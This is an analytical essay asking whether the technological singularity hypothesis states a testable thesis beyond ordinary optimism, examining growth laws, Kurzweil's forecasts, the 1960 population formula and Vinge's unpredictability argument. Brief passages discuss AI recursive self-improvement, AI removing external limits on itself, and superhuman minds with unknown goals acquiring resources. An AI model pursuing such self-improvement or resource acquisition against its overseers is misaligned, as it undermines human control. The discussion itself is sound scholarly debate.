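# Does the singularity hypothesis have a precise thesis that ordinary technological optimism lacks?

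## The complaint, and what a distinct thesis would have to say

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological change breaks with the earlier course of human history, usually because greater-than-human intelligence has begun to drive it. Mathematicians, computer scientists, economists, philosophers and novelists have written about it since the 1950s. Some mean a date at which a growth curve goes to infinity. Others mean the moment when machines start to design better machines, or a point beyond which people can no longer foresee events. Some writers are also transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to exceed their present biological limits.

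Critics complain that the singularity hypothesis is just technological optimism under a more striking name. Technological optimism is the expectation that technology will keep improving and do much good, without any particular growth law, mechanism or break in history behind it. These critics think the literature offers a mood and some extrapolated curves instead of a thesis. To differ from optimism, a singularity hypothesis has to claim that some definite quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a turning point in history.

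### One sentence in an obituary

The word "singularity" entered the subject through one sentence in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live. He wrote that this acceleration gives the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

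That is the whole remark, in Ulam's paraphrase, and he gave no date for the conversation. He quotes von Neumann directly only in the sentence before it, about the chance that humanity will lose interest in science. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value. Both men knew this, but the remark contains no function and no variable, so it is hard to read the phrase as more than a mathematician's figure of speech. "Gives the appearance of approaching" is also cautious, and later writers have tended to drop the caution. Eden (2016), for example, in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, credits von Neumann with having forecast the singularity's arrival.

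Von Neumann published his own diagnosis of a "rapidly maturing crisis" in *Can We Survive Technology?* (Fortune, 1955). He argued that the industrial revolution had continued safely because it always had more territory to spread into, but that by the twentieth century the world had become too small and too badly organized politically for that. This is a definite claim about why acceleration becomes dangerous, but most people who cite the 1958 remark want to make a different one.

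The computer scientist Amnon Eden ran into this confusion when he set out to assess the critics. He thinks the debate about advanced AI is entirely legitimate, which makes his testimony more telling. Many of the objections looked valid to him, but Eden reports that by 2009 he had reached no satisfying conclusion, because it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. Accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, consequences and timescale, whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans, whether it was an event or a period, and whether history had already contained others like it. At the time, he doubted that the notion was coherent at all. He later concluded that careful accounts do share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work).

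Eden (2010) drew up five questions for the European conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich in October 2010. What exactly does the hypothesis claim? Does it have any empirical content, and if so, how could evidence refute or corroborate it? Is a singularity a discontinuity, like a phase transition, or a long process, like the historical "waves" of the futurist Alvin Toffler? What evidence from economics or the history of technology points to one by 2050? What, if anything, is accelerating, and by which metric?

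The last of these is the most serious, because "technology" has no unit. Writers on acceleration have plotted computations per second per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through a system relative to its mass, and the shrinking gaps between milestones in evolution and history. These quantities need not change together. More than once, computing has become vastly cheaper during a decade of ordinary economic growth.

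### Four ways to grow

"Accelerating" is ambiguous too. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes absolute from relative growth. Absolute growth is the amount a quantity gains per unit of time, so a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage gain, so a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4. Anything that grows by a constant percentage is accelerating in absolute terms but steady in relative terms.

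Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10 percent a year. Four standard growth laws fit this start but give very different results later. Under linear growth, the quantity gains 0.1 every year. Under exponential growth, it keeps growing at 10 percent a year. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises, in this example in proportion to the quantity, so that when the quantity has doubled it is growing at 20 percent a year. Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth, then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling, which the table sets at 100.

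| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.45 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | – | 7.08 |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | – | 61.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

The dashes mark dates for which the hyperbolic formula, 1/(1 − t/10) with t in years, gives no meaningful value. As t approaches 10, the denominator approaches zero and the value grows without bound. At exactly 10 the formula is undefined, and beyond 10 it gives negative numbers, which mean nothing here. In mathematics, a point like t = 10 is called a singularity. The exponential formula, e^(t/10), has no singularity because it gives a finite number for every date.

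Exponential growth also has no special moment along the way. A quantity growing at this rate doubles about every seven years, both at the start and a century later. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the axis, and it moves when somebody redraws the chart at a different scale. Many of the best-known trend curves in the literature, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, are exponential, so a writer who relies on them has to find the turning point somewhere else, presumably in some threshold that the curve crosses.

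Exponential growth can also be slower than people assume. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even one that doubles every two years takes twenty years. He thinks this is why most authors who describe a sudden explosion of machine intelligence propose growth that is faster than exponential.

The exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 5 percent for twenty years, which is well within the error of most historical measurements of technology. Two decades of data that fit an exponential are therefore about equally good evidence for a logistic curve that will soon level off. To expect the growth to continue, one needs some reason beyond the data.

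World population is the standard cautionary case. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made the exact claim, fitting a hyperbolic model on which the population would become infinite by 2026. That has not happened, and the United Nations' 2019 projection, which Thorstad cites, has the population flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100.

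No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic law is sensibly read as a claim that the percentage growth rate will keep rising over a very wide range, until the law stops holding. People can test that claim long before the final date. In the table, the growth rate has to reach 20 percent by year 5 and 100 percent by year 9, so if it is still 10 percent in year 5, the law has already failed. The population model failed in this way when its growth rate, which had to keep rising, fell decades before 2026.

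A thesis about the singularity can be precise without claiming hyperbolic growth. Eden thinks that the word, as people now use it, owes more to black holes than to functions that become infinite at a finite point. This is a doubtful reading of a remark between two mathematicians, but a fair reading of much that came later. The black-hole version needs a different kind of break, and its proponents must explain what breaks.

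### What the other side expects

To judge whether the singularity hypothesis makes a distinct claim, we need to compare it with what people who reject it expect to happen. The view that AI is mostly hype makes that comparison too easy. The most careful recent alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor.

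Their main argument is that faster invention does not remove the delays that come after it. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people decide to use the products, and organizations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electrification is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the gains from electric dynamos hardly showed in productivity statistics. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little good. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

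Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in AI. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and similar games by playing against itself. Both improve through a feedback loop, but this took hours for AlphaZero and over two decades for the cars, because developers can't let cars crash millions of times to collect training data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to arrive over decades.

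The essay is a demanding comparison because it grants so much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely and that sudden improvements in methods can happen. They even allow that recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in an AI system's ability helps to produce the next, might speed up research on methods without bound, although they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. So predictions that AI will transform most industries, that models will keep getting better, or that AI will help to build AI don't set the singularity hypothesis apart, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all three.

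Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), rejects a narrower claim, that an AI system could remove the important limits on it by improving its own design. It argues that those limits lie outside the systems, in law, institutions and the physical world. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the opposite view. Members of the Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, expect a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to end with models so capable that estimates of what AI cannot do no longer matter. This disagreement is factual, and it remains even if both sides are enthusiastic about technology.

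The two sides do not quite disagree about discontinuity, however. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* side describes progress as continuous, with a rapid acceleration around the time that AI systems automate AI research. Neither side's argument requires progress to be literally discontinuous. A slow start would not prove the normal-technology side right either, because a change could take forty years and still be unlike any before it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on an online forum, objects that gradual impacts do not imply that AI resembles past technologies.

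The normal-technology view also has trouble with precision. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they discount experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway, which raises the question of what ethical experiment would count. In the guide they call their core thesis "a very weak claim" and add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anybody doubt it. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was stating the condition at the start of a talk: Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct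 and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The framework's defenders need a definition of that discontinuity about as much as its opponents do, because without one nobody can tell when the framework no longer applies.

### Five questions

Together, Eden's questions and the population forecast suggest what a distinct thesis has to contain. Anyone who proposes one should be able to answer the following questions.

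1. Which quantity will grow? Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents, and grants for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense. His patience runs out at the suggestion that this intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. He asks, reasonably, for a notion of intelligence on which that figure is true and also does the work the argument needs.
2. By which growth law? "Faster and faster" fits both the exponential and the hyperbolic column of the table, and the two have quite different consequences.
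3. Through which mechanism? The mechanism is the reason to believe that the curve will not turn out to be logistic.
4. At which threshold, and by what date? Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers whom Thorstad quotes, set the bar at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. A hundred or a thousand times what, though? IQ points will not do, since Eden himself expects such measures to become meaningless for minds of that kind.
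5. Which observation would refute it? If the answer is only that growth will run away eventually, every disappointing decade is compatible with the claim.

Even with full answers, the thesis is distinct only if Narayanan and Kapoor would deny at least one of them. Otherwise it is a precise version of what nearly everyone already believes.

A proposal can do badly on these questions in different ways, and critics often confuse them. The remark in Ulam's obituary is vague. It does not specify what we should observe, so no observation counts for or against it. That does not make it false, and someone may yet make it precise. The 1960 population forecast was precise but wrong. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2090 is precise and testable but not yet tested, which is not a defect. The AI Futures Project's loop is more like the eclipse prediction than the obituary remark. It has a window,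 roughly 2027 to 2035, and will become properly testable once its proponents specify what measurement would show that the loop has begun.

Ulam recalled that after the Second World War, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. This forecast was specific enough that Ulam could later write that it "proved fortunately wrong". Von Neumann's remark about the singularity was too vague for Ulam to judge in this way.

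Two popular criticisms of the singularity hypothesis, that it is false and that it makes no claim at all, therefore can't both be true of the same version. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, because its growth assumptions are so strong and the support for them so thin. He may be right, but then the version he attacks does make a claim. Versions that use another quantity or growth law would each still need their own refutation.

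## Kurzweil's claim that technological change accelerates predictably

Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known attempt to turn technological progress into a law. He belongs to the accelerating-change school, one of three that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes, and he holds that progress speeds itself up along curves regular enough to extrapolate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the two dates he is known for. He expects that in 2029 AI will match people at everything they can do, and that by 2045 people will merge with machines and so "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". He calls this merger the Singularity.

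Kurzweil has hardly changed his dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both 2029 and 2045. This consistency makes his predictions easier to check than those of most writers on the subject.

### How better tools lead to better tools

The law begins with feedback. People use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, so each improvement speeds up the one after it. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil used computers as the example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computer workstations, which worked out many details of the next generation's design.

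Investment adds a second feedback loop. As computation becomes cheaper, companies find more uses for it and spend more on improving it, so the growth rate rises.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that any one technical basis, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve and levels off as the method reaches its limits. He argues that engineers then move to a new paradigm and growth continues. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

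The essay contains a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar, and let W be the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. When he adds spending that rises exponentially on its own account, the equations lead to double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate also rises exponentially. (The solution he prints has only t² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but this is a slip in the algebra and the equations do support his conclusion.)

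Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because in reality a better circuit, a better wiring method and a better processor design multiply one another's effects. If he had assumed instead that each new unit of knowledge multiplied V by a fixed factor, V would have grown at a rate proportional to its square. This is the hyperbolic law, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether the law of accelerating returns contains a mathematical singularity therefore depends on a simplification that Kurzweil chose out of caution, not on the basis of measurement.

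### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil's best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each, he gives the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. Exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curve upwards. He estimates that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

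This quantity is a good choice because it has a unit, doesn't depend on any one kind of hardware, and allows definite forecasts. Kurzweil puts the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he gets by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity around 2023.

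Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card allows a rough check of Kurzweil's forecast. It went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, a little under $1,000 in 2001 prices. It performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations per second, which falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 240. It can also perform about 6.6 × 10^14 of the lower-precision 8-bit operations that suit neural networks, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 30. The 8-bit comparison is fairer because Kurzweil's forecast assumes neural-network arithmetic.

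Kurzweil would say that an error of a factor of 30 delays a predicted date by only a few years, and on a curve that doubles every year he is right. But the error also bears on the shape of the curve. His fitted formula gives about 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. Getting from there to the graphics card takes between 15 and 18 doublings in 23 years, or one every 15 to 18 months. In the formula, the doubling time shrinks from 14 months to 11 over the same period. One product is thin evidence, but it suggests that exponential growth continued without the extra acceleration. The card is also a flat silicon chip, so the fifth paradigm was still in use three years after the latest end date his prediction allowed, and the sixth had not yet replaced it.

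Even if the formula had held, nothing unusual would happen to the curve in 2045. The doubling time would have fallen to about eight months by then and would keep falling, to about four months in 2100. In 2045, $1,000 would buy computing power equivalent to about 120 million human brains, compared with about 40 million a year earlier. Kurzweil considers the multiple reached at that date large enough to count as a transformation, but someone with a higher or lower standard could move the date by a decade using the same curve.

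### The argument from acceleration

Kurzweil's reasoning has a general form, which Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, set out as an argument with three premises:

1. The history of technology shows that progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. We have good reasons to expect this acceleration to last for at least several more decades.
3. If it does last, technology will become so powerful that it radically transforms our bodies, minds, societies and economies.

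The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely.

The problem is that "accelerating" must mean the same thing in all three premises. If it means growth in Thorstad's absolute sense, an ordinary optimist will accept the first premise, and probably the second. But an economy that grows by 2 percent a year is also accelerating in this sense, and nobody infers that it must remake the human body by the middle of the century. If "accelerating" means that the percentage rate is itself rising, the third premise becomes much more plausible, but the first becomes a bold claim about all of technological history and needs evidence from outside the computer industry. Kurzweil cites other curves, for DNA sequencing, communications and the number of computers on the internet, but these are all information technologies, and he picked them because they grow fast.

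### The milestone chart

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The first gap, from the origin of life to cells, is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is fourteen years. The points lie close to a straight line.

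Kurzweil chose the events himself, and he admits that the chart reflects his own view of what was important. He maintains that the line doesn't depend on his selection, and to show this he overlays fifteen lists of key events, from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others. These lists follow the same line, but they are not independent. Two are by the physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled them from sources that include at least ten of the other thirteen.

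All the lists were also written from the recent end of the timeline, and people know the recent past in far more detail than the remote past. A historian who thinks in powers of ten might pick one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap between events would be nine-tenths of the earlier event's distance from the present, so the points would form a straight line whatever the real pace of change. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have produced the same line, with the countdown ending around 1900.

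Modis's list shows signs of grouping distant events together while listing recent ones separately. One entry covers the Cambrian explosion, the arrival of plants on land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which together span more than 200 million years. The transistor and the internet get separate entries 45 years apart, though a historian in the year 2500 might well put both under one heading.

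None of this shows that the acceleration is an illusion. A typical Stone Age century clearly saw less technical change than the twentieth century did. But the choice of events affects the curve most at its recent end, and the forecast depends on that end.

A second problem is purely mathematical. Kurzweil describes the growth in his chart as exponential, and says that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. If it had always doubled that often, the rate a thousand years ago would have been about 10^30 times lower. Yet in the 2001 essay he estimates that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and takes a few years now, a difference of perhaps a hundredfold. Kurzweil does add that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so he isn't committed to a constant doubling time. But the chart implies hyperbolic growth in particular, because if every gap between events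 is proportional to the time remaining before some date, the rate of events is proportional to one divided by that time.

### One list, opposite forecasts

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, works this out. Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of long-run history in Moscow, is puzzled that Kurzweil explains the function 1/x correctly a few pages after the chart and never connects the two. He took the 27 dated milestones on Modis's list, which Kurzweil reprints as further support, and turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. He then looked for the date of infinity that gave the closest fit. The result was

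rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year and the rate is in milestones per year. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list of about twenty "biospheric revolutions", mostly from Russian scientific works and without a single source in common with Modis. Korotayev applied the same method to it and got nearly the same curve, with infinity in 2027. In both cases the formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation.

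Korotayev says that he had serious doubts about the choice and dating of these milestones, and that the agreement between the two lists overcame them. It probably should not have overcome all of them. Modis and Panov used different sources, but both compiled their lists within a few years of 2000, so any distortion that comes from looking back from that date will appear in both. The near-perfect fit is also weak evidence, since the gaps run from billions of years to decades, and almost any list with a roughly constant ratio between successive gaps would score very high. The singularity's date depends on the last few entries, because moving it by 25 years makes no visible difference to the fit for an event two billion years ago. Panov's own calculation from his list had put the singularity in 2004.

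The fitted formula also predicts later milestones, though nobody seems to have pointed this out. With a numerator of about 2, each gap between milestones takes up about half of the time that remains. Modis dates his last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to 1995. The next ones, each as important as agriculture or the industrial revolution, should then have come around 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another due in the second half of 2026. But no rule defines what counts as a milestone, so defenders of the curve can always supply a missing one afterwards. For 2012, they could cite the neural networks that transformed image recognition that year.

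Korotayev reads the singular point as an inflection, after which the pace of change slows down for good, rather than as a point where the curve reaches infinity. He thinks the slowing began some decades ago. Modis, who compiled the milestones that Kurzweil presents as a countdown to the Singularity, had reached a similar view from the same data. Korotayev reports that Modis puts the fastest growth in complexity at around 2000 and expects deceleration afterwards, because he takes complexity to follow a logistic curve. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, a later article on the same trend, also casts doubt on whether it will continue, and compares it with population growth.

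Kurzweil answered this kind of objection before Modis published his list. Critics point to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replies that such S-curves apply to single paradigms, while technology as a whole escapes them by moving from one paradigm to the next. He says technology draws mainly on the tools it has already produced and the inventiveness of people in a changing market, both of which he calls relatively unbounded. He estimates that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain it until after this century.

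The reply is correct that a flat stretch in one technology does not prove that the larger trend has ended. But a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new ceiling is a constant multiple of the last and the replacements arrive at regular intervals. If the ceilings rise by equal amounts, the total grows linearly, and if the replacements come later and later, it flattens. The feedback gives engineers better tools for finding the next paradigm, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and economists have found that research productivity has been falling. Kurzweil's evidence for regular replacement is the record of computing, where one paradigm had replaced another four times by 2001.

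### The population formula

The 1960 population forecast has already put a hyperbolic law of this kind to a long test. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Demographers usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for a species that can communicate. More people can form a more effective coalition against nature, so the growth rate rises with the population. The best fit was

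N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. At 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, N becomes infinite. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

The formula also implies that each year's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The table compares both with what happened.

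| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In early October 2026, with five weeks to go, the formula requires about 1.7 trillion people. There are about 8.3 billion.

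The table shows how long the formula appeared to work. In 1975 the population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. Yet the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and had been falling for a quarter of a century. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula still held long after it had failed, because earlier growth can keep a total on track for decades.

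The way the law failed is a problem for Kurzweil's reply about resources. Population growth slowed because couples across most of the world began to have fewer children, not because people ran out of food or land, as the rabbits did. A process can stop accelerating while it still has plenty of resources, because the people who drive it change what they do.

Von Foerster's paper says that the population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has, and it closes by asking how to hold family size to a little above two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he did not believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. Korotayev similarly reads his own formulas as signs that a pattern is about to end.

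### From cheap computation to a break in history

Kurzweil's answers to the five questions depend on whether he is talking about computing or about technological change in general.

| Question | Computing | Technological change in general |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Paradigm shifts per year, or "order and complexity" |
| Which growth law? | Double exponential | Exponential in the text, hyperbolic in the chart |
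| Which mechanism? | Better design tools, more spending, new paradigms | The same, extended to all of evolution |
| Which threshold? | One human brain for $1,000, around 2023 | A billionfold rise in intelligence, by 2045 |
| What would refute it? | A doubling time that stops shrinking | Nothing that he specifies |

The claim in the computing column is a proper thesis, but an ordinary optimist could accept all of it, since Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change doesn't require chips to stop improving.

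Kurzweil's claim about overall progress comes close to being testable in one place. In 2005 he estimated that the whole twentieth century had achieved about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He predicted that the world would achieve as much again by 2014, and once more in the seven years after that. If he was right, the years from 2000 to 2021 brought twice as much progress as the whole twentieth century, which produced aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer. Most people would say that this did not happen. But Kurzweil gives no method for adding up progress, so he can always reply that they have added it up wrongly.

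Kurzweil argues for a connection between the computing curve and a break in history. He grants that human-level intelligence takes more than enough hardware, and that the software is the harder part. He preferred to get the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods, and he expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also expected computers to learn to read in the 2010s and then work through the world's literature, which is much closer to how today's AI systems acquired their abilities. Once a machine reaches the human level, he argues, it must go far beyond it, because machines are faster, forget nothing and can copy a skill to one another in seconds. They could then redesign themselves, and each redesign would make the next one quicker.

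The price curves add little to that argument beyond a date for the hardware. They don't show that copying the brain will work, or that a machine that matches people will be good at improving machines. Kurzweil also says that there is "no discontinuity" in his curves and that growth rates stay finite, so the rupture exists only from the point of view of people without enhanced minds, who will no longer be able to keep up.

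Kurzweil's defense of the law also depends on intelligent machines. Critics objected that paradigm shifts cannot keep coming faster, because people would be unable to keep up with them. Kurzweil replies that nonbiological intelligence will take over and continue the trend. But the law is supposed to give us confidence that such intelligence will arrive on time, and beyond a certain speed the law holds only if it does. Past that point, his forecast depends on machines that improve themselves, and the smooth curve up to 2005 is no evidence that they will.

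## Vinge's claim that prediction fails once greater-than-human minds exist

Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought that nobody could trust a curve beyond that point. In an essay for the magazine Omni in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", in the sentence that Klainerman (2026) quotes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

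Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He distinguished it from ordinary progress, writing that without superhuman minds there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

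The black-hole comparison can mislead. At the center of a black hole, general relativity gives infinite values and stops making predictions for anybody. The event horizon lies further out. It hides the interior from people outside, but a traveler who crosses it may notice nothing special. Vinge explained in 1998 that he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, and that he did not expect anything to become infinite. (When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the world was past the event horizon, he meant a point of no return.)

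### The argument

Vinge argues mostly by analogy, but his reasoning needs three premises:

1. To forecast human affairs, people have to model the minds that will shape them.
2. Nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own.
3. Once greater-than-human minds exist, they will shape human affairs.

It follows that human forecasts will fail from then on. Yudkowsky states the second premise most clearly in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argues that to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move next, you would have to play at its level.

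This premise is much weaker for minds that are merely fast. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed "weakly superhuman", and a slower person could in principle reach the same conclusions with enough time. His argument depends on "strong superhumanity", which he illustrates by suggesting that a dog's mind, however much it was sped up, would probably not produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

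The physicist Michael Nielsen disputed the third premise in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He argued that very intelligent beings may be neither willing nor able to run everything, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, because their interests mostly differ. If superhuman minds want something that people don't care about, large parts of human life will remain as predictable as before.

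### Four routes and two dates

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human minds could arise, and he took the number of routes as a reason for confidence.

| Route | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | Superhuman at chess and some other tasks; general superiority not shown; no accepted test for being awake |
| Large networks that "wake up", together with their users | No sign of it |
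| Interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman | Brain implants help some paralyzed people to communicate; healthy people use screens and speech |
| Biological improvement of the human intellect | No drug or genetic change has produced a superhuman mind |

Only the first route has prompted serious disagreement about how close the goal is. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts in October. He accepts that many such results are correct but denies that they show a capacity to invent new theories or to sustain self-improvement without people. He expects people to make the major advances in AI design for the foreseeable future. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will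 be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions, but his prediction covers only that one field.

The third route shows how loosely Vinge defined the threshold. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. By that standard, the route had already succeeded before he gave his talk.

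Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive during the next thirty years. That period ended in March 2023 without any generally superhuman mind. His claim that the means to create one would exist by then is harder to judge. If somebody builds such a mind in 2029 with methods that already existed in 2023, Vinge's defenders could say that the means had existed on time. He also said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and just over four years of the window remain. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, which calls belief in the Singularity a faith, treats 2030 as his absolute deadline, but he said only that a later date would surprise him. In September 1998 he ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome.

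To his credit, Vinge said what would count as evidence against his prediction. If the Singularity was not coming, he expected hardware performance to start leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Computing power per dollar kept growing instead, as the graphics card in the last section shows. In 1998 he added a second test, based on software. He would bet on stagnation if programmers kept to deterministic "software engineering", but thought the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to nondeterministic methods that resembled biology. In that case, animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years. In 2012, neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, transformed image recognition.

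That was a good forecast, but it concerns the period before superhuman minds exist, when even Vinge thought people could make forecasts. A superhuman mind could arrive in 2029, within his window, and turn out to be quite predictable.

### What a weak chess player can predict

"Unpredictable" could mean that people can predict nothing about the world after superhuman minds arrive. It could mean only that they cannot predict what those minds will do on a particular occasion. Or it could mean that a novelist or planner cannot describe the resulting world convincingly.

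Chess shows that superior intelligence alone does not make everything unpredictable. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. As the gap in skill grows, the moves become harder to predict, but the result becomes easier. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take about 91 percent of the available points over many games, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to take about 99 percent.

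The beginner, however, knows that the rules are fixed and that the grandmaster is trying to win. Nobody has a complete list of the moves open to a superhuman mind in the real world, and its goals may be unknown. The chess example therefore shows that people can predict some outcomes if they know the other mind's goals. If they don't, they can predict only outcomes that would serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources.

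The claim that people can't predict a superhuman mind's actions is much safer, and Yudkowsky's remark about Deep Blue supports it. But people may be able to predict those actions with help. A beginner watching a grandmaster game with a chess program running can see who is ahead and which move is probably next, because the program analyzes the position. People could likewise ask one superhuman mind what another will do, if they have reason to trust the answer.

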